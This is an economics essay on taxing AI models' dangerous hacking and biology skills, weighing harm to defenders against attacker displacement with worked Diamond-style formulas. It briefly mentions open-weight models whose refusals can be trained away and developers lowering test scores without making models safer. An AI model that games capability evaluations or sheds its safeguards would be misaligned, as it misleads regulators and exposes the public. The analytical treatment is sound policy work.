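# Taxing Dangerous AI Capabilities: Costs to Beneficial Uses and the Incentive to Remove Skills

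## What a tax on dangerous AI capabilities would be

A capability tax would charge AI developers more the higher their models scored on tests of dangerous skills, regardless of what the developers spent on training or earned from sales. The skills that worry governments most are breaking into computer systems and helping someone make a disease-causing organism. No government levies a capability tax. The reasoning behind it is about a century old, and the main difficulty in applying it to AI is that people who repair software and develop vaccines rely on the same skills.

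### Corrective taxes

Economists call a tax of this kind a corrective tax, or a Pigouvian tax after Arthur Pigou, who set out the argument in 1920. Some activities cause external harm, meaning harm to people who are neither buyer nor seller. One of Pigou's examples was factory smoke. The smoke harms the neighbours, but the factory doesn't pay for that harm, so the price of its goods doesn't include it. A corrective tax makes the factory pay for the harm.

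Suppose a factory makes a $50 profit on an extra tonne of output, and the smoke from that tonne does $80 of damage next door. Without a tax, the factory produces the tonne, and society as a whole is $30 worse off. With an $80 tax on the smoke, the factory stops, unless it can fit a filter for less than $50. If the profit were $100 instead, the factory would produce the tonne and pay the tax, which would also be the right outcome because the gain exceeds the damage. The tax leaves the decision to the firm but makes the firm count the damage as one of its own costs.

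The best tax is harder to calculate when an activity also has an external benefit, meaning a benefit to outsiders that the price doesn't reflect. A patch for a widely used program protects millions of people who never paid for it, so the best tax on a skill that produces both patches and attacks is lower than it would be if the skill produced only attacks.

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey from Carnegie Mellon University, add that the base of a corrective tax (what is taxed) must be something the taxpayer can still reduce. Otherwise the tax raises money without changing behaviour. A capability tax appears to meet this condition, since a developer can train a skill out of a model, never teach it, have the model refuse requests that call on it, or keep the model in-house. It is less clear that a developer can reduce the dangerous skill alone. If skill at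 finding software flaws is tied to skill at writing software, the developer may only be able to lower its tax bill by making the product worse.

### Compute, tokens, revenue or danger

Most proposals for taxing AI would tax something other than dangerous capabilities. A compute tax would charge for the computing power that goes into a model. A revenue tax would take a share of an AI company's sales. A token tax would charge for the fragments of text that a model processes and produces. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, define it as a surcharge on model use at the point of sale.

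If two models cost the same to train and sell equally well, but only one can break into a company's network, all three of those taxes fall on both equally. Only a capability tax gives a developer a reason to build the model without that ability.

A small model can also be dangerous. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which took very little compute to train by the standards of large language models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, tried to account for this. It required developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but lowered the threshold to 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Compute counts also leave out much of what happens after the main training run. According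 to the same article, many methods for improving a finished model add as much capability as a fivefold increase in training compute, and a few add more than a twentyfold increase would.

So capability is a better tax base than compute. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes capabilities as an imperfect proxy for risk and training compute as an even less direct one. But compute is easier to measure. Christoph (2026) argues in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* that cloud providers already meter computing by the hour, while judgements about capabilities are subjective. Under Christoph's scheme, a regulator would cap the total compute available for high-stakes training runs, and developers would trade permits for it. The scheme would still take capability into account through a multiplier. Independent evaluators would assess each developer, and one that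 showed stronger safeguards and a lower risk of misuse would need fewer permits per unit of compute.

That is probably the closest recent proposal to a capability tax, except that a developer could keep a dangerous skill and still pay less by guarding it well. In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) would skip the evaluations and tax training runs directly, at a rate that rises faster than their size, because he sees scale as the source of the danger.

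*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) proposes an earlier, related tax, T = RM, where R is the revenue from an AI system and M is a score between 0 and 1 for how far the system pulls the future away from what people want (its misalignment). The tax ranges from none of the revenue at M = 0 to all of it at M = 1. Replacing M with a danger score would turn this into a capability tax. But a developer that gives its model away has no revenue, so it would owe nothing however dangerous the model was. To cover freely downloadable models, a capability tax needs a charge that does not depend on revenue.

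### How testers measure dangerous skills

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking skill with short, self-contained tasks graded from "technical non-expert" to "expert". A model might have to work out what a program does without seeing its source code, or find and exploit a weakness in a website. AISI also measures each task's length by the time a human expert would need, and uses a model's success rates to estimate the longest task it can finish with a given probability. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on estimates for the rest, which may be too high or too low. It runs separate tests on practice networks, where a model has to chain together many steps of an attack. Biology requires more indirect methods, because it would be too dangerous to test whether a model can help make a real pathogen. Testers commonly ask the model hard-to-look-up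 questions, written by specialists, about why a laboratory procedure failed, or they compare novices who have the model's help on a harmless task with novices who have only the internet.

These scores could serve as a tax base, though an awkward one. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's suite held 95 tasks in the spring of 2026, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the expert-level ones, against 48.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. A tax proportional to that score would have charged GPT-5.5 about 1.5 times as much. Both models are now out of date, and models are saturating many of the established tests, which is why Irregular created *FrontierCyber*, a newer test that uses real systems with no planted flaws. Once every leading model scores close to full marks, a tax on the score is nearly a flat fee, and no developer can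 save much by making its model a little less dangerous.

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models such testing as an estimate of a lower bound on what AI systems can do. Testers can miss a skill that is there, but they can hardly record one that isn't. This is a reason to test more thoroughly in a safety assessment, but when a tax bill depends on the result, the developer benefits from less thorough testing.

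### One skill, two uses

A dual-use skill is one that serves both harmful and beneficial purposes, and finding flaws in software is the standard example. A program might copy whatever a user types into a fixed stretch of memory without checking the length. An attacker who notices the missing check can write an input that overruns that memory and takes control of the machine, while a maintainer who notices it can add the check. Both do the same work to find the flaw. Maintainers also often build a working attack to confirm that a flaw is real before working on a fix, so a tax on writing attacks but not on finding flaws would still affect some of them.

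The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly says the capabilities that speed up the discovery and patching of vulnerabilities may also lower the barrier for attackers. Defenders already use these capabilities. In a two-week exercise, AISI had a range of leading models search a staging copy of its research platform for misconfigurations, and its staff found and fixed several real problems.

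An example from biology is predicting how a virus will change. Influenza mutates from season to season, and manufacturers need months to produce a vaccine, so health authorities have to choose the target strains well before the season starts. A model that could forecast which mutations will let the virus evade existing immunity would help them choose better. Someone building a weapon could use the same forecast to learn which mutations to look for, so the overlap between beneficial and harmful uses is, if anything, closer than in software.

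A small change can make a beneficial AI tool dangerous. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes the case of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery system that designed molecules while avoiding toxic ones. When researchers had it look for the most toxic molecules instead, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents and new compounds that it predicted to be as deadly or deadlier. Both uses relied on MegaSyn's ability to predict toxicity, so a tester who measured that ability could not have told from the score how anyone would use it.

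### What governments have proposed instead

Legislators are interested in taxing AI but have trouble defining what they would tax. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a US think tank, asked "What counts as one robot?" in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). When legislators have passed a tax, they have tended to choose something easy to measure. In 2026, Virginia approved the first statewide US tax tied to data centres' electricity use, but kept a large tax break for the same industry (Taylor, 2026, *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*).

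The longest list of options comes from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group at Vanderbilt University. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, sorts them by target:

| Target | Options | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 10 | electricity, water, emissions |
| Chips | 2 | tariff or export fee |
| Data | 3 | surveillance data, data brokers |
| AI companies and products | 10 | revenue, tokens, windfall profits |
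| Automation | 4 | robots, layoffs |
| General tax reform | 5 | value-added tax, wealth tax |

None of the 34 uses dangerous capability as its tax base. Their stated aims concern public revenue, fair shares, jobs, the burden on communities near data centres, and the power of large companies.

Faivre and Cen come closer, because they count cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse among the external harms of AI. But for large models with dual-use capabilities, they suggest a tax on excess or windfall profits, which would at least reach the firms that gain most from building such models. They acknowledge that this tax does not distinguish good uses from bad or price any particular harm at the margin. By their own condition on the tax base, it is hardly corrective, because a developer that removed the hacking skill from its model and kept the same profits would owe the same tax.

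Faivre and Cen also discuss lower taxes for firms whose systems do well on public benchmarks for safety, fairness or privacy. This is loosely like a capability tax in reverse, but a safety benchmark may measure how a model behaves when someone asks for help with an attack, while a capability test measures whether it could give that help. Faivre and Cen warn that firms may learn to satisfy the benchmark while changing little about the underlying risk, and a capability tax would have the same problem.

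They also point out that exemptions can spare particular actors or activities to preserve beneficial uses. Here, that would mean a defensive exemption, which would relieve uses or users shown to be defensive from the tax. A hospital's security team would then not have to pay a higher price for the model because of the harm that criminals do with it.

*Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Eyal and Arbel, 2025) aims at safety directly, with tax credits for safety research and escalating penalties for breaking rules. But a developer that complied would pay nothing extra for a dangerous model. Existing governance also relies on requirements rather than charges. Under the company policies described in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers must add security and safeguards when there is evidence that a model is nearing a threshold for help with bioweapons or cyberattacks.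 The laws and bills compared in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* repeatedly require developers to identify potentially dangerous capabilities and reduce the risk. Much of the measurement that a capability tax would need is therefore under way, but nobody has based a charge on the results.

### Two questions, and the evidence available

Whether to tax dangerous AI capabilities depends largely on two things. The first is the size of the dual-use penalty, which is the beneficial use lost when the tax makes a dual-use skill more expensive or leads developers to remove it. The people who lose that use are mostly defenders, such as software maintainers and biodefence laboratories, along with medical researchers whose work overlaps with theirs. The penalty may be small if these users are few, have good substitutes, or can get an exemption that works.

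The second question is whether removing a taxed skill reduces real hazard. A lower test score doesn't by itself make the world safer, because the skill may return when someone trains the model further, and attackers may switch to another model that has it. The worst case for the tax is that law-abiding defenders lose the skill while attackers keep it.

No one has tried this tax, so all the evidence is indirect. Economic theory can show the direction of a tax's effects and which quantities determine the outcome, such as how easily attackers can switch models, but it can't provide values for those quantities. Experiments on removing skills are good evidence on whether removal lasts, because researchers can remove a skill, try to restore it and measure the effort required. But these experiments study a model in a laboratory, without a market, so they don't show where attackers would go next.

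The record of commercial models helps with that, because companies already limit some skills for their own reasons, and one can see what defenders lost and what rivals kept offering. But this evidence is subject to selection bias, because a company that gives up a skill voluntarily probably did not need it much, whereas a tax would also affect developers for whom the skill is worth a great deal.

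Older taxes and controls on dual-use goods are the only source of evidence from governments imposing actual costs on firms, and the best available guide to how well exemptions work. Most of those goods were physical. An inspector can weigh a drum of chemicals, but anyone who has a copy of a model can duplicate it for almost nothing, so an exemption that worked tolerably for chemicals could be abused much more for software.

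## Economic theory on pricing a skill that has harmful and useful uses

A regulator that knew what every user was doing with a model could raise an attacker's price by the damage the attack causes and lower a defender's price by the benefit to outsiders. Louis Kaplow of Harvard University describes this pairing of taxes and subsidies as Pigou's ideal. A capability tax can't do this because it makes the skill itself more expensive, and the developer usually can't tell attackers from defenders, so everyone faces the same surcharge. Faivre and Cen similarly call taxation a blunt instrument because it can burden people whom legislators never meant to tax.

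In *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing* (1973), the economist Peter Diamond worked out the best single rate for a similar problem. On a congested road, some drivers get in the way more than others, but all pay the same toll. The best rate is an average of the harms that different users cause, with the most weight given to those who cut back most when the price rises.

### Deriving the best single rate

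Suppose group i buys x<sub>i</sub> units of the skill, where a unit might be an hour of a model's time spent searching code for flaws. Each unit costs c to supply and does external harm e<sub>i</sub>, which is negative if the unit benefits outsiders. The government charges a tax of t per unit, and competition between developers keeps the price at c + t. Struyven (2012), in *Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing*, a set of course notes from MIT, derives Diamond's result. In simplified notation, the steps are:

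1. Each group keeps buying until one more unit is worth no more to it than the price. The last unit it buys is therefore worth c + t.
2. Total welfare W is the value that all groups get from their use, minus the cost of supply, minus the external harm. The tax payments drop out, because the government returns the revenue to the public.
3. When the tax rises by a dollar, group i changes its use by x<sub>i</sub>′, normally a negative number. For each unit it gives up, society loses a value of c + t, saves the supply cost c and avoids the harm e<sub>i</sub>. The net loss is t − e<sub>i</sub>.
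4. Adding up the groups gives dW/dt = Σ(t − e<sub>i</sub>)x<sub>i</sub>′.
5. Welfare is highest where this sum is zero, which gives the best rate:

t* = Σe<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>′ / Σx<sub>i</sub>′

If every user causes the same amount of harm, the tax t* equals that harm, as in an ordinary corrective tax.

### A worked example

Say that each dollar of tax cuts defensive use by 8 units and attacks by 2. An attack unit does $50 of external harm, and a defence unit brings $10 of external benefit. The first dollar of tax then prevents $100 of harm and forgoes $80 of benefit. The best rate is

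t* = (50 × 2 − 10 × 8) / 10 = $2

That is far below the $50 of harm from each attack unit. If defenders cut back by 9 units and attackers by 1, the best rate is −$4, so the government should subsidise the skill for everyone, including attackers.

| Attackers' share of the units given up | Best single rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | −$4 |
| 17% | about $0 |
| 20% | $2 |
| 50% | $20 |
| 100% | $50 |

Even the best rate may achieve very little. *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies* (Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues, 2018) gives a formula for the welfare lost when tax rates are wrong. In its simplest form, the loss from each group is half the squared error in its tax rate, multiplied by how much its purchases change per dollar of price, and the total is the sum across groups. This assumes that each group's response per dollar is constant and that neither group's price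 affects the other's purchases.

The ideal rates in the example are $50 for attackers and −$10 for defenders. With no tax, the errors are $50 and $10, and the loss is ½(50² × 2 + 10² × 8) = $2,900. With the best single tax, $2, the errors are $48 and $12, and the loss is $2,880. That tax recovers $20 of a possible $2,900, or less than 1%. Any rate above $4 does worse than no tax. A $50 tax, set to match the harm attacks do, would raise the loss to $14,400, nearly all of it from work that defenders no longer did.

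 These numbers are only illustrative, and a market in which attackers respond more strongly to price would look better for the tax.

### What the assumptions contribute

The derivation assumes that developers sell at cost. If they charge a markup, users have already cut back, and the best tax is lower by roughly the amount of the markup. With a $3 markup, the $2 tax in the example becomes a $1 subsidy. Only a few companies sell the strongest models, so this correction could matter. The correction is rough because markups generally change when policy does, as Jacobsen and colleagues point out.

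The derivation also assumes that the public gets the revenue back. If the government wastes some of it, the tax costs society more than the formula allows for.

The most questionable assumption is in step 2, which counts everyone's gains, including what attackers get out of their attacks. Many people would say that a thief's gain from theft shouldn't count. Without it, an attack unit costs society $50 of external harm plus the cost of supplying the unit, with nothing on the other side. The value that users lose by cutting back now matters only for defenders, so only their 8 units stay in the denominator. If a unit costs $10 to supply, the best rate is

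t* = ((50 + 10) × 2 − 10 × 8) / 8 = $5

When the responses are 9 and 1, the result is still a subsidy, of about $3.30. Leaving out attackers' gains therefore raises the rate, but in this example the rate depends more on who responds to the price.

### Why responsiveness matters and the share of users doesn't

The formula doesn't include the number of attackers among a model's users. *The Welfare Impact of Indirect Pigouvian Taxation* (Knittel and Sandler, 2013) explains why with an example about cars. Suppose the owners of clean cars drive the same distance whatever petrol costs, while the owners of dirty cars drive less when it costs more. The best petrol tax then equals the full harm from a dirty car, even if most cars are clean, because the tax doesn't change how far anyone drives a clean one.

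If every defender were a bank that would pay almost any price for security, and every attacker were a petty criminal who would give up rather than pay a few dollars, a $50 tax would be right even with 99 defenders for every attacker. If the defenders were instead unpaid maintainers of free software and the attackers were intelligence agencies, a subsidy would be best even if attackers outnumbered defenders.

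Nobody has measured how these groups respond to price, but unpaid maintainers have small budgets, and a ransomware gang can earn far more from one break-in than it spends on a model. Casual attackers may be much more sensitive to price and could account for a large part of the response.

The best tax rate depends on how many attacks stop, which may be fewer than the units attackers no longer buy from taxed developers. Suppose one of the two attack units in the example moves to an untaxed model. Each dollar of tax then prevents $50 of harm but still forgoes $80 of benefit, so the best rate falls from $2 to −$3. Defenders can switch models too, which would raise the best rate.

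Attackers may also respond to what defenders do. Diamond allows for a similar response on roads, where drivers care about congestion as well as the toll. Struyven gives an example with two drivers, one who responds to the toll and one who mostly wants to avoid traffic. A toll drives the first off the road, the emptier road attracts the second, and the best toll is zero even though each driver harms the other. In software, a tax that reduces defensive work leaves more flaws unpatched, which makes attacking more rewarding. If each dollar of tax cut defence by 8 units and thereby raised attacks by 1, the best rate would be a subsidy of nearly $19. Diamond concludes that the price should be lower when the most harmful users care little about price and a lot about congestion. Well-funded attackers who look for poorly defended targets fit that description fairly well.

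### Exempting defenders and subsidising them

If the government could identify defenders perfectly and exempt them, the average would include only attackers, and the best rate would rise from $2 to $50. In the example, this would recover $2,500 of the possible $2,900, so a good exemption is worth far more than a carefully chosen single rate.

The missing $400 is the external benefit of defensive work that still doesn't happen. Suppose scanning a program for flaws costs its maintainer $10, and the scan is worth $7 to the maintainer and another $10 to the program's users. The total value of $17 exceeds the cost, but the maintainer won't pay $10 for something worth $7 to them. An exemption doesn't change that decision, since it only returns the price to $10. A subsidy of $10 per unit would change it, and would lead defenders to do all the work whose total value exceeds its cost.

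The government could do this by collecting $50 a unit from everyone and paying $60 back to users who show that they are defenders. But someone posing as a defender would also gain $60 a unit, compared with $50 under a plain exemption, so a subsidy makes leakage more tempting.

### How well uniform taxes have worked

Petrol taxes offer the best measurements of what a single rate can do when users differ. Knittel and Sandler used about 120 million records from California's vehicle emissions tests to estimate how drivers of different cars responded to petrol prices between 1998 and 2008. The ideal policy would charge each car for its own emissions, but the best uniform petrol tax removed only about 30% of the welfare loss from three local air pollutants (carbon monoxide, hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides), and only 25% in the second half of the period. The published version, *The Welfare Impact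 of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation* (2018), puts the share removed at less than a third.

The tax performed this poorly even though drivers of the dirtiest cars responded most to price, which works in a uniform tax's favour. When petrol prices rose by 10%, the quarter of cars that emitted the most nitrogen oxides covered about 2.9% fewer miles, while the cleanest quarter covered slightly more. This was partly because people with low incomes tend to own dirtier cars and to be more sensitive to price. The difference in response made the best uniform rate about 50% higher than a simple average of the harms. A capability tax faces the opposite pattern if the worst attackers are the users who respond least.

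Letting each county set its own tax rate removed less than 5 percentage points more of the loss, while scrapping the dirtiest tenth of cars removed another 14 points. Varying the tax by type of car, and especially by age, helped most. Age worked well because the authorities could observe it easily and it was closely related to emissions. A capability tax would need a fact about users that is similarly easy to observe and closely related to harm.

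Cars are also an easier case than hacking skills because every petrol car pollutes, so a uniform tax at least gives all drivers a reason to pollute less. A tax on a dual-use skill discourages beneficial use by defenders, which is why the $2 tax recovers less than 1% in the example. The 30% from California is therefore probably an optimistic guide for hacking skills.

Jacobsen and colleagues studied the effect of taxing something only loosely related to harm. US fuel-economy rules act like a tax that rises with the fuel a car burns per mile, so they treat two models with the same rating alike, even if one is typically driven twice as far before being scrapped. The rules achieved only about a quarter to a third of the gain available from a policy that also accounted for lifetime mileage. Random errors in the fuel-economy tests did much less damage, and policy using the older, noisier ratings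 still achieved more than 95% of the ideal gain. These percentages measure improvement over a flat tax on all cars, so they aren't directly comparable with the 30% from California, which is measured against no tax.

A capability score, like a fuel-economy rating, doesn't measure how people use the product. If the comparison holds, finding out who uses the skill would help more than making the tests more precise.

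Alcohol taxes suggest a partial remedy. If all pure alcohol is taxed at one rate, Diamond's approach sets that rate at the average extra harm across drinkers. The British Academy's *Designing alcohol taxes* explains that if heavy and light drinkers prefer different products, a government can do better by taxing the products linked to more harm at a higher rate. Griffith, O'Connell and Smith (2018), in *Tax design in the alcohol market*, found that heavy drinkers in the UK buy systematically different drinks, and that varying the rates brings larger gains when more of the harm comes from heavy drinkers.

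A capability tax could similarly put a low rate on finding flaws and a higher rate on skills that attackers use disproportionately. Staying hidden inside a network after a break-in might be such a skill, although security firms that stage mock attacks use it too.

### Catastrophic harm

Diamond's average works worst when a few users do most of the harm. Knittel and Sandler derive a formula for when harm per mile follows a lognormal distribution, with most cars fairly clean and a few very dirty. The share of the loss that the best uniform tax removes is then the square of the ratio of median to mean harm. If the mean is twice the median, the tax removes a quarter of the loss. If the mean is ten times the median, it removes 1%. When an AI helps people make pathogens, the typical user does no harm, but one user might kill millions. The formula doesn't strictly apply there, but the trend suggests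 that a uniform tax would remove very little of the loss.

The best rate also becomes impossible to estimate. The $2 example could include a small chance that someone uses the model for an attack that does $10 billion of harm. If each dollar of tax reduces the expected number of such attacks by one in a billion, the best rate rises to $3. If the reduction is one in ten million, the best rate is $102. A regulator could not learn from market data which reduction is closer to the truth. The discussion-paper version of *Tax design in the alcohol market* reaches a milder form of this conclusion, that when harm is highly concentrated, simple summary measures can show which way to change the rates but not what the rates should be.

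If the one catastrophic attacker doesn't respond to price, that attacker has a weight of zero in the formula, and the best rate returns to $2, as if the danger didn't exist. The formula is correct, because a surcharge wouldn't have stopped the attack. A tax on use is therefore the wrong tool for this danger, and preventing the attack depends on keeping the skill from the attacker. A capability tax could help only if it led developers to remove or guard the skill.

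### When developers and regulators disagree about the risk

A tax on developers may also fail because they don't believe the harm is likely. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a single developer with a new AI system, a population of N identical households, and two periods. In the first period, the developer can sell to everyone or test the system with a limited group. A larger test group is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is. In the second, it releases the system widely or withdraws it. Each extra user does a little harm to every household and to the developer, so society bears N + 1 shares of the harm. The developer considers only its own share, so without regulation it releases too much.

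One remedy is to tax the actual damage after it occurs. This works perfectly if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk. But a developer that is more optimistic than the regulator expects a small bill, or none if it is certain its system is harmless, so it releases systems that the regulator would have held back.

The other remedy is to tax the expected damage in advance, using the regulator's own estimate. A capability tax is a tax of this kind. In the model, an advance tax comes very close to producing the right decision about wide release. For that decision, it needs correcting only for the developer's own share of the harm, which is tiny when N is large.

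The problem arises during the testing period. An optimistic developer expects the test to go well, so it values testing more than the regulator does and tests on too many people. For example, if the chance of learning something rises with the square root of the group's size, a developer that rates the ratio of benefit to cost in testing twice as high as the regulator does will want a group four times as large. To correct for this, the regulator would have to know what the developer believes, and the developer could lower its tax by pretending to be more worried than it is.

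When developers' beliefs are hidden, the best tax on testing is again a compromise between the types of developer, with each type weighted by how much it responds to the tax. This is Diamond's problem with optimistic and cautious developers in place of attackers and defenders.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose testing followed by approval instead. If the risk is uncertain enough, the regulator caps the number of people in the test, then uses the results to approve the system or order its withdrawal. The cap works whatever the developer believes, because every developer in the model wants to test on at least that many people. It also works when a developer can't pay for the damage it causes, whereas taxes on actual damage fail in both of the model's periods if they can't exceed the developer's revenue. This difference matters a great deal for catastrophes.

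In their updated paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026, which restricted access to the Claude Mythos model, as a real case of limited release. They also consider a first release that nobody can reverse, as when a developer lets anyone download a model. Releasing the system as a test is then useless, so the regulator should allow it if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms and forbid it otherwise.

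The case against taxes applies only to taxes that charge the same amount per licence. A tax that confiscates the developer's revenue whenever it makes the wrong choice can achieve the same outcome, though that is close to a ban. The model also evaluates every outcome using the regulator's beliefs and assumes that developers are never more pessimistic than the regulator. If the regulator is wrong about the risk, its cap will be wrong too. In a 2025 model by the economist Joshua Gans, which Guerreiro and colleagues discuss, advance taxes can achieve the ideal outcome when the government can set them without restrictions.

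For dual-use skills, a more serious limitation is that the households in the economic model are identical and harm grows in proportion to the number of users, so a small test can reveal what a wide release would do. The harm from hacking or biology skills depends on whether a dangerous person is among the users, and a test group of a thousand vetted professionals may not include one. Such a test could show what the AI can do and give defenders time to fix flaws, but it would reveal little about how many attackers would use the AI after a wide release.

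## Economic theory on how developers would respond to the tax

A government would probably charge a capability tax per model rather than per use. Suppose a developer owes $20 million a year because its model can break into computer networks, and the amount is the same however many people use that skill. Since extra customers don't increase the tax, the developer's most profitable price stays the same, and attackers may pay no more than before. The tax mainly affects whether the developer keeps the skill or removes it.

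### The possible responses

How much a developer can save depends on what the government tests. To tax the model, the government would measure the skill with refusals and other safeguards switched off, wherever the developer keeps the model, while to tax the service, it would measure only what members of the public can get the model to do.

| Response | Lowers a tax on the model? | Lowers a tax on the service? |
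|---|---|---|
| Pay | No | No |
| Unlearn the skill | Yes | Yes |
| Withhold it from training | Yes | Yes |
| Block it at use | No | Yes |
| Restrict release | No | Yes |
| Move abroad | Yes, if the tax stops at the border | Only by giving up domestic customers |

A developer that pays the tax instead of removing the dangerous capability does not reduce the hazard. Large companies are the most likely to pay, since they can cover the tax from many customers' fees. Faivre and Cen warn that a firm may also treat the payment as a moral licence to carry on.

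Unlearning lowers either tax, but the skill may be restored, and the developer may still hold the earlier version of the model. A thief who takes that version gets the skill intact, so a tax on the model would have to cover stored versions too. Withholding material from training leaves no such copy, but the developer has to do it before knowing what the finished model will score. General improvement in the model, or information from a user, may also make up for the missing material.

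If a developer only blocks a skill at use, anyone who steals the model or gets around its refusals can still use that skill. If the model is available for download, users can also train the refusals away. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a downloadable Chinese model. If users can still trick such a model, stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical, and further training can weaken its protections. Downloadable models should therefore be tested with their safeguards off, even under a tax on the service.

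Restricted release keeps most attackers out, but a spy could still steal the model, an employee could misuse it, or the model could do damage on its own during the company's work. Faivre and Cen point out that taxing only purchased AI services could encourage firms to develop AI in-house. Similarly, a tax on the service could leave the most dangerous models untaxed inside a few companies, while outside defenders went without them.

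Faivre and Cen also expect that some firms would move training to places with lower taxes. A model trained abroad is just as dangerous, since attackers can reach it over the internet, and the government that levied the tax has less power to inspect it. A tax on domestic sales is harder to escape because the customers stay where they are.

Finally, a developer could make its model score lower on the test without making it any safer. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2021) documents how carmakers gamed the EU's carbon emission ratings in a similar way.

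### When removal pays the developer and when it helps society

A developer that cares only about profit drops a skill if

T > P + C

where T is the tax saved, P is the profit lost and C is the cost of removal. Removal helps society if

H(1 − s)(1 − r) > B + C

H is the expected harm through this model. Displacement moves a share s of that harm to other models, and restoration brings back a share r of the rest. B is the value that legitimate users and third parties lose even after the users switch to the best alternative.

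Suppose H is $100 million, r is 0.25, B is $40 million and C is $5 million. The result then depends on how many attackers can go elsewhere:

| Displaced share (s) | Harm prevented | Value lost plus removal cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $60m | $45m | $15m gain |
| 0.4 | $45m | $45m | $0 |
| 0.6 | $30m | $45m | $15m loss |

The developer makes the same calculation in all three rows. Displacement and restoration don't affect its tax bill unless the skill returns in time for the next test, and the developer takes B into account only to the extent that customers pay for the skill.

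Unpaid maintainers of free software can't pay for the benefit they pass on to its users. Suppose most of the $40 million is benefit of this kind, and the skill earns the developer only $2 million in profit. The developer will then drop the skill if doing so saves more than $7 million in tax. With a $20 million tax, it will drop the skill even when losing it costs society $15 million.

Conversely, if the skill earned the developer $60 million in profit from banks and security firms, the developer would pay the $20 million tax and keep it, even if s were 0.2 and removing it would help society. Society's rule leaves out the developer's profit, P, because rivals that take over the customers also take over the profit. Any profit that rivals did not pick up would be a further loss to society.

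For the two rules to agree whatever removal costs, the tax saved would have to be

T = H(1 − s)(1 − r) − B + P

With P at $2 million, that is $22 million when s is 0.2 and −$8 million when s is 0.6. The negative value means the government should pay the developer to keep the skill. A regulator that charged for the whole $100 million of harm would set the tax far too high in both cases, because removal prevents only part of that harm. But a regulator can't infer s, r, B or P from a test score.

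The table may understate the value of removal, because it keeps B fixed while s changes. Where attackers can find a good alternative, defenders often can too. If s were 0.6 but defenders' losses fell to $10 million, removal would gain $15 million. But sometimes only attackers can switch, perhaps to a stolen or foreign model that a hospital's rules forbid its staff to use.

Displacement also depends on what other developers do. If two equally good models have a skill and only one developer removes it, nearly every attacker can switch to the other model, whereas if both remove it, attackers have no comparable model to use. A tax on all suppliers can therefore work when one company's voluntary removal would not, although a single untaxed supplier abroad might be enough to undo it.

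### Rewarding only what the test measures

Paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores may lead them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use this example to introduce a general problem. An employer can measure one of a worker's tasks but not another, and both tasks compete for the worker's attention. In simplified notation, if the measurement is exact, the best reward for a unit of the measured task is

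V<sub>1</sub> − kV<sub>2</sub>

where V<sub>1</sub> and V<sub>2</sub> are the values to the employer of a little more of the measured and the unmeasured task, and k is how much of the unmeasured task the worker gives up for each extra unit of the measured one.

A capability tax rewards a developer for lowering its model's test score, but much of the work that protects the public goes unmeasured. Suppose an hour of staff time spent lowering the score prevents $3,000 of harm, and an hour spent protecting the model from theft prevents $5,000. If each extra hour on the score takes 0.4 hours from security, the best reward for the public is 3,000 − 0.4 × 5,000 = $1,000 per hour spent lowering the score. If it takes 0.6 hours, the best reward is zero, even though lowering the score is useful and the test is perfectly accurate.

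The tax also wouldn't reward developers for preserving defensive uses. Engineers might find it quicker to remove everything a model knows about computer security than to remove only the knowledge that attackers need, and doing so would reduce the tax bill by at least as much.

In the most extreme case that Holmstrom and Milgrom analyse, the unmeasured task is essential. A homeowner can easily see whether a builder finishes on time, but can't measure the builder's care. If the job is worthless without that care, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality. This result assumes the builder will do some careful work without a bonus. AI developers similarly have their own reasons to protect their models, such as keeping them from competitors.

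The comparison with teachers probably overstates the problem for a large AI company, which can hire more security staff, while a teacher has only so many hours. The tasks might also make each other easier. For example, engineers who learn to test for a skill may become better at spotting its misuse. In the model, this kind of overlap justifies a larger reward.

Holmstrom and Milgrom describe constraints as substitutes for incentives when performance is hard to measure. They also observe that factories that pay by the piece often monitor quality carefully. A government could likewise require minimum security regardless of a model's score, and check how well the model still does defensive work after the developer removes a taxed skill.

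### Bunching just below a threshold

If the tax began at a particular score, developers would have a reason to keep their models' scores just below it. Economists call this response bunching. Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, distinguishes two causes: a kink, where the tax rate changes, and a notch, where the total tax owed jumps.

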